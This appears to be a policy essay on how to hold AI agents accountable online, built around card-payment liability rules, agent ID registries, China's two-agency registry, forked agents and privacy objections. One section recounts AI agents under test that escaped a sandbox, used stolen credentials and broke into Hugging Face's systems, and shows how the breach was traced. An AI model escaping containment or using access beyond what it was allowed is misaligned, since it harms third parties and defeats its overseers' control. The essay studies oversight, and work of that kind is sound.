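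By Visa's count, the number of US merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from about 390,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in 2019, roughly 80% of the total. Counterfeit fraud at merchants that accepted chip cards was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Today 75% of face-to-face Visa payments in the United States are taps, which also use a new code for each purchase.

Some of the fraud moved to remote purchases, where the buyer only types in a card number and nobody asks for the chip's code. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip didn't cause all of that increase.

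The rule applied only after a fraud had happened, so an honest customer who swiped a card cost the shop nothing extra, and nobody had to treat a magnetic-stripe payment as suspicious. A liability rule therefore doesn't need a minimum share of actions to be signed, unlike a rule that refuses unsigned actions or sends them for a manual check. It also puts the cost of fraud on someone who can help prevent it, since any merchant could buy a chip reader.

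A similar rule for agents would face difficulties that chip cards did not. The first is that online merchants already bear most fraud losses, so threatening to make them pay for fraud on unsigned orders would change little. The network would instead have to relieve them of fraud losses on signed orders. If 1% of the wholesaler's $500 orders are fraudulent and thieves sign as often as honest buyers do, that relief is worth $5 per signed order, but it is worth nothing if thieves never sign, because signed orders are then already free of fraud. The offer is therefore most attractive to merchants, and most expensive for banks, when signatures are least useful for detecting fraud. Banks would presumably want a say in which agents may sign.

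The agent's developer has to add the signature, so a shop can't install one as it could a chip reader. The shop can only accept or refuse what arrives. If the rule led shops to refuse unsigned agents, the wholesaler's 99% threshold for refusal would apply again.

Finally, the shop has to know that the buyer is an agent. Chip cards were easy to recognise because the bank knew which cards it had issued with chips. But an agent disguised as an ordinary browser would fall under the old rules for online purchases, and worse terms for unsigned agents would give developers another reason to disguise them.

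## Agent ID registries

A card network can tell a shop which agent placed an order, but only for agents it has approved. Several proposals would link agents of all kinds to a person or company that is responsible for them. Most would keep the name in a registry, as governments do for vehicle number plates, and release it only if something goes wrong. Websites would then have to decide how to judge an agent that has no ID.

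### What an ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. The model's name isn't enough because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if somebody has hijacked one of them.

The ID would combine a unique identifier with other information. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested the developer's description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that it created or that created it. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure. The ID also needs a signature, because otherwise anybody could copy it onto another agent and an innocent user might take the blame.

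Chan and colleagues expected demand for agent IDs from governments, online services, and people and companies that want to deal only with agents they trust. In one of their examples, a user's agent creates helpers at several AI companies, and each helper makes scam phone calls. If every helper's ID links to the agent that created it, police can trace the calls to the user. They conceded that police could probably do this from Internet addresses too, but more slowly. The scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing software that doesn't issue them, unless the telephone service refuses agents without one.

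They recommended letting in an agent without an ID but limiting how fast it can send requests. They also worried that agents with IDs might come to deal mainly with one another, which would leave users little choice about having an ID.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's ID from two things it can carry. "Identity binding" links the agent to a legal person, and "certification" provides assurance about some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use. A trusted intermediary could hold the legal person's name so that it needn't be published, much as an Internet provider knows its customers' names and can give them to the police in a criminal investigation.

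A company then called TRUSTe certified websites by selling them privacy seals, often without checking the sites' privacy policies. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman, who found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. So h was higher than s, and a missing seal was evidence in a site's favour. An ID registry that accepts anyone who pays could have the same problem.

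### One order and one investigation

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more concrete design, from a workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, held in August 2026. The café's order might go like this:

1. The café owner registers her agent with an independent registry. The registry records that she answers for the agent and issues a pseudonymous identifier, which reveals nothing about her.
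2. She also files an "agent profile", which lists the AI model, the tests it has undergone, the company that supplies the agent, her own name and what the agent may do.
3. The agent sends its order to the wholesaler with the identifier.
4. The wholesaler decides how much to check.

Checks are optional and grow with the stakes. The amounts below are invented:

| Order | What the wholesaler checks | What it learns |
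|---|---|---|
| $60 of samples, paid in advance | Nothing | Nothing |
| $500 of beans | Whether the identifier exists | Somebody answers for this agent |
| $20,000 of beans on credit | Parts of the profile, if the agent permits it | The agent's spending limit and the owner's name |

Suppose the $500 payment turns out to be fraudulent. The wholesaler has the order and the identifier, and asks the registry who is behind the order so that it knows whom to sue. In the stricter version of the design, a neutral third party holds the name and discloses it only through a legal process.

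Without a registry, someone investigating an agent's action might have only the name the agent gave itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical break-in in which the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name wouldn't show whether Anthropic, Claude's developer, had ordered the break-in or the agent was working for another company.

The registered name may still be the wrong one, for example if a thief has hijacked the café's agent or paid somebody to register for him.

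Everybody who sees a car sees the same number plate, but Hadfield and colleagues call their identifiers "pairwise", which normally means that each website sees a different one for the same agent. This stops shops from combining their records of what the café buys, but it also means they can't tell that one agent has cheated ten of them unless they all ask the registry.

### China's divided registry

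*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national registry in China that splits the link between agent and person across two government bodies. The first author, He, works for a technology company, and the co-authors work for state bodies involved in the system. The registry was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, so the paper has no figures on its use.

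A person first proves their identity, partly with a face scan, in an app run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a reference number, but not the person's name, to the State Information Center, a government data agency. The center links that number to the public key of each agent the person registers. The agent can then prove to a website that a verified person registered it, without revealing who.

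Neither the center nor the ministry can trace an agent alone, so a legal authority has to get the reference number from the center and take it to the ministry, which looks up the name. Websites that want accountability can demand the proof at each call and keep it as evidence, while others can accept agents without it. As of July 2026, no Chinese law required anyone to register an agent in this system.

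### Copied, forked and merged agents

Unlike a person, who has one body and usually one passport, an agent can split into versions that then develop separately ("forking"), run as a thousand identical copies, or merge with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years" and tracks which agents came from which.

Chan and colleagues suggested in a 2024 paper that when a conversation splits into two branches, each branch should get a new ID with a link to the original. An agent assembled from several others should also get a new ID, linked to its components. But AI companies can't always see when this happens. A user may run a program at home that combines the answers of two companies' agents, or paste an old conversation into a new session, which breaks the link.

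In China's simpler system, helpers that use their parent agent's connection to the registry share the parent's key. They don't need to be registered individually, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a signature then doesn't show which helper acted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends IDs that distinguish even identical helpers.

A key shared by all copies of an agent is enough to find a responsible person, since every copy leads to the same owner. Responsibility is harder to assign for merged agents, because two owners may each blame the other's half. Separate IDs are more useful for finding out what went wrong, or for shutting down one faulty copy while the rest keep working.

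*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that agents can't transfer. It also recommends that organisations deploying agents renew the credentials when the underlying model changes.

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, an Internet-Draft that expired in November 2026, Drake (2026) tried to make false identities expensive. His proposal ties an identity to a security chip whose key nobody can copy, so 1,000 such identities need 1,000 devices. Agents without a chip can register at a lower level of trust. Drake doesn't require a human operator, however, so the wholesaler might be able to confirm that an agent is the same one that ordered last month but have no one to sue.

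Copies can also make a missing ID weaker evidence of harm. Suppose 95% of honest agents have an ID and no harmful agent does, so the likelihood ratio for a missing ID is 20. Each agent then creates nine short-lived copies as helpers, and only half of the registered agents' helpers carry an ID. If all agents and helpers send the same number of requests, the share of honest requests that carry an ID falls to 52% and the likelihood ratio falls to 2.1, even though no operator has left the registry.

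### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two companies' accounts show how they worked out who was responsible:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous agent has broken in, and that it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, which is a customer, asks whether the breach affected its data |
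| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account its agents had used, and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could reconstruct what the agents had done but did not know which AI model they used. On 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their evidence. According to a technical report by OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account that OpenAI had identified. OpenAI (2026) published its statement the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure (The Record, *OpenAI models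 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

If the agents had carried registered IDs and shown them, Hugging Face could have looked them up in the registry and contacted OpenAI at once. But the agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open Internet, and they used stolen credentials. OpenAI would have had little reason to register them for use on other companies' websites, and the agents would have had no reason to identify themselves. Hugging Face could have inferred almost nothing from a missing ID unless its honest users' agents normally showed theirs.

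A separate ID for each agent in OpenAI's own logs might have helped more, because OpenAI could then have seen sooner which test runs were involved. A company can introduce such IDs without waiting for others to do the same.

Hadfield and colleagues use the breach to argue for IDs, because a malicious operator might have covered its tracks. The worry is fair, since OpenAI investigated its own systems and came forward, which a malicious operator wouldn't do. But such an operator also wouldn't show Hugging Face a valid ID in its own name, so a registry would help mainly if the operator had needed an ID earlier, for example to rent the computers its agents ran on.

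### What a missing ID would mean

How much we can infer from a missing ID depends on who has to have one. The table assumes that 1% of requests are harmful and uses invented adoption rates. In the last three rows, half of the harmful agents have an ID.

| Who needs an ID | Honest requests with an ID (s) | Harmful requests with an ID (h) | Likelihood ratio for a missing ID | Chance of harm if it is missing |
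|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; registration is voluntary | 5% | 2% | 1.03 | 1.0% |
| Agents that want to open a bank account | 99.5% | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| All agents, at a website that can recognise them | 99% | 50% | 50 | 34% |
| All agents, at a website that can't | 56% | 50% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

When registration is voluntary, a missing ID is almost no evidence that something is wrong. Operators have little reason to register, since an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it (Chan et al., 2025).

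A rule for certain activities works much better. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. A bank can ask for a missing ID, so it doesn't need to treat the absence as evidence of fraud. Suppose asking costs an honest customer $5 in delay and stops half of all fraudulent applications, each of which would cost the bank $5,000. Asking is then worthwhile even before any honest agent has an ID, if honest operators can register quickly and the thieves the bank turns away can't.

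Under a general mandate, a missing ID would prove that somebody had broken the rule. But most unregistered agents could still be harmless, as with the FCC's "presumptively unlawful" phone calls. In the third row, two out of three unregistered agents are harmless.

The last row uses the earlier mix of web traffic, in which 430 of every 1,000 requests come from people, who don't need an agent ID. For the mandate to be effective, websites would have to ask people to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues list that burden as a drawback of agent IDs, and a general mandate would impose it far more widely than a rule for bank accounts would.

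### Laws and bills in 2025 and 2026

China has come closest to legally requiring agent IDs. On 6 November 2026 its industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices that come with an AI agent installed. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), agents used on these devices should carry a unique identity code, with reference to a series of national standards. The devices must also undergo tests of the agent and assessments of fraud risk to get a network licence.

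Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) explains that manufacturers can't sell a phone or tablet in China without that licence, so the penalty would fall on the manufacturer, not on the person who uses the agent. But it isn't clear that a device would fail for lack of a code, because the notice says that devices "must" undergo the tests, whereas agents "should" have a code. Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (South China Morning Post, 2026) covered the standards behind the code in June. Those standards are also only guidance, according to 新浪网's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

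The notice wouldn't help websites much. It covers agents on consumer devices, not those on a company's servers, and an agent with a code might not show it to every website. Winzheng expects regulators to use the code to trace an agent's version and supplier, which wouldn't identify its user. The notice also bears on the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because the ministry wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, as 周 (2026) reported in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*.

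The United States had no federal law on AI identity in April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. In some situations, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this disclosure doesn't identify the system.

Argentina's Congress is considering a bill proposed by President Javier Milei to create a new kind of company that people own but only agents run, and Delaware introduced a similar bill in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues present these as ways to give agents a legal status, so that others can sue them. An agent without that status would lack its benefits, which is different from being penalized for not registering.

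### Honest operators without an ID

Some honest operators would stay out of a registry even if registration were free. A programmer who runs an open-source agent on her own computer has no AI company to issue her an ID. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that such people might have to use a company's service or be locked out. They suggested a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt. That would remove the cost, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, and an equally simple issuer for agents couldn't identify a responsible person.

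Researchers may need to go unrecognised, like the Consumer Reports price checker. A pseudonymous ID would hide who runs an agent, but not that it is an agent.

An agent ID registry may itself endanger a journalist or dissident in a repressive state. Chan and colleagues (2025) list threats to personal safety and to whistleblowers among the drawbacks of binding agents to names. Registering abroad may not help. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will have to refuse tracing requests from countries without them unless their own courts would approve, and that the market for agents will split between these two groups of countries. Honest agents from one group may then arrive at websites in the other with no ID, or with one the website doesn't accept.

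Chan and colleagues advise slowing unregistered agents rather than blocking them. This would protect these operators, and it would matter more as adoption rose. A bank might reasonably require an ID anyway, but a public library's website would have a much weaker case for requiring one.

### The surveillance objection

People may soon use agents to shop, book doctors' appointments and look for jobs. A registry that can link each agent to its user could therefore expose far more about a person than a vehicle registry does. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues compared IDs to the cookies advertisers use to follow people between websites, and warned that governments could force AI companies to reveal who was using a particular agent.

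Defenders of registries usually answer privacy concerns by saying that a registry can link an agent to a person without revealing who that person is. Some add that without such a registry, businesses may demand everyone's name. Many companies that sell identity systems for agents already treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. If websites accept a pseudonymous ID instead, their users gain some privacy.

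That works well when the threat comes from shops and advertisers, but poorly when it comes from the state. He and his colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both Chinese agencies can identify anyone in the system. The State Information Center can also see which agents belong to the same person, even without knowing the person's name. They think dividing the data at least means that a trace leaves records at both agencies. They also write that nobody should build this kind of registry where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing. They don't say whether courts in China can.

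Several organisations could each hold part of the cryptographic key that reveals names, so that tracing would require enough of them to agree. He and colleagues accept that this would prevent abuse better than their own design, but note that the state would probably appoint those organisations too. Anonymous credentials, like those Rescorla and Barnes proposed for bots, would avoid storing the link at all, but then nobody could trace a harmful agent to its operator.

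The checks can also leak information. If the wholesaler checks every order with the registry, the registry's operator learns where the café shops and how often, even if the registry never reveals a name. The agent could instead carry a signed, short-lived credential that the wholesaler can check without contacting the registry. The operator would then learn about the café's orders only when somebody reported a problem.
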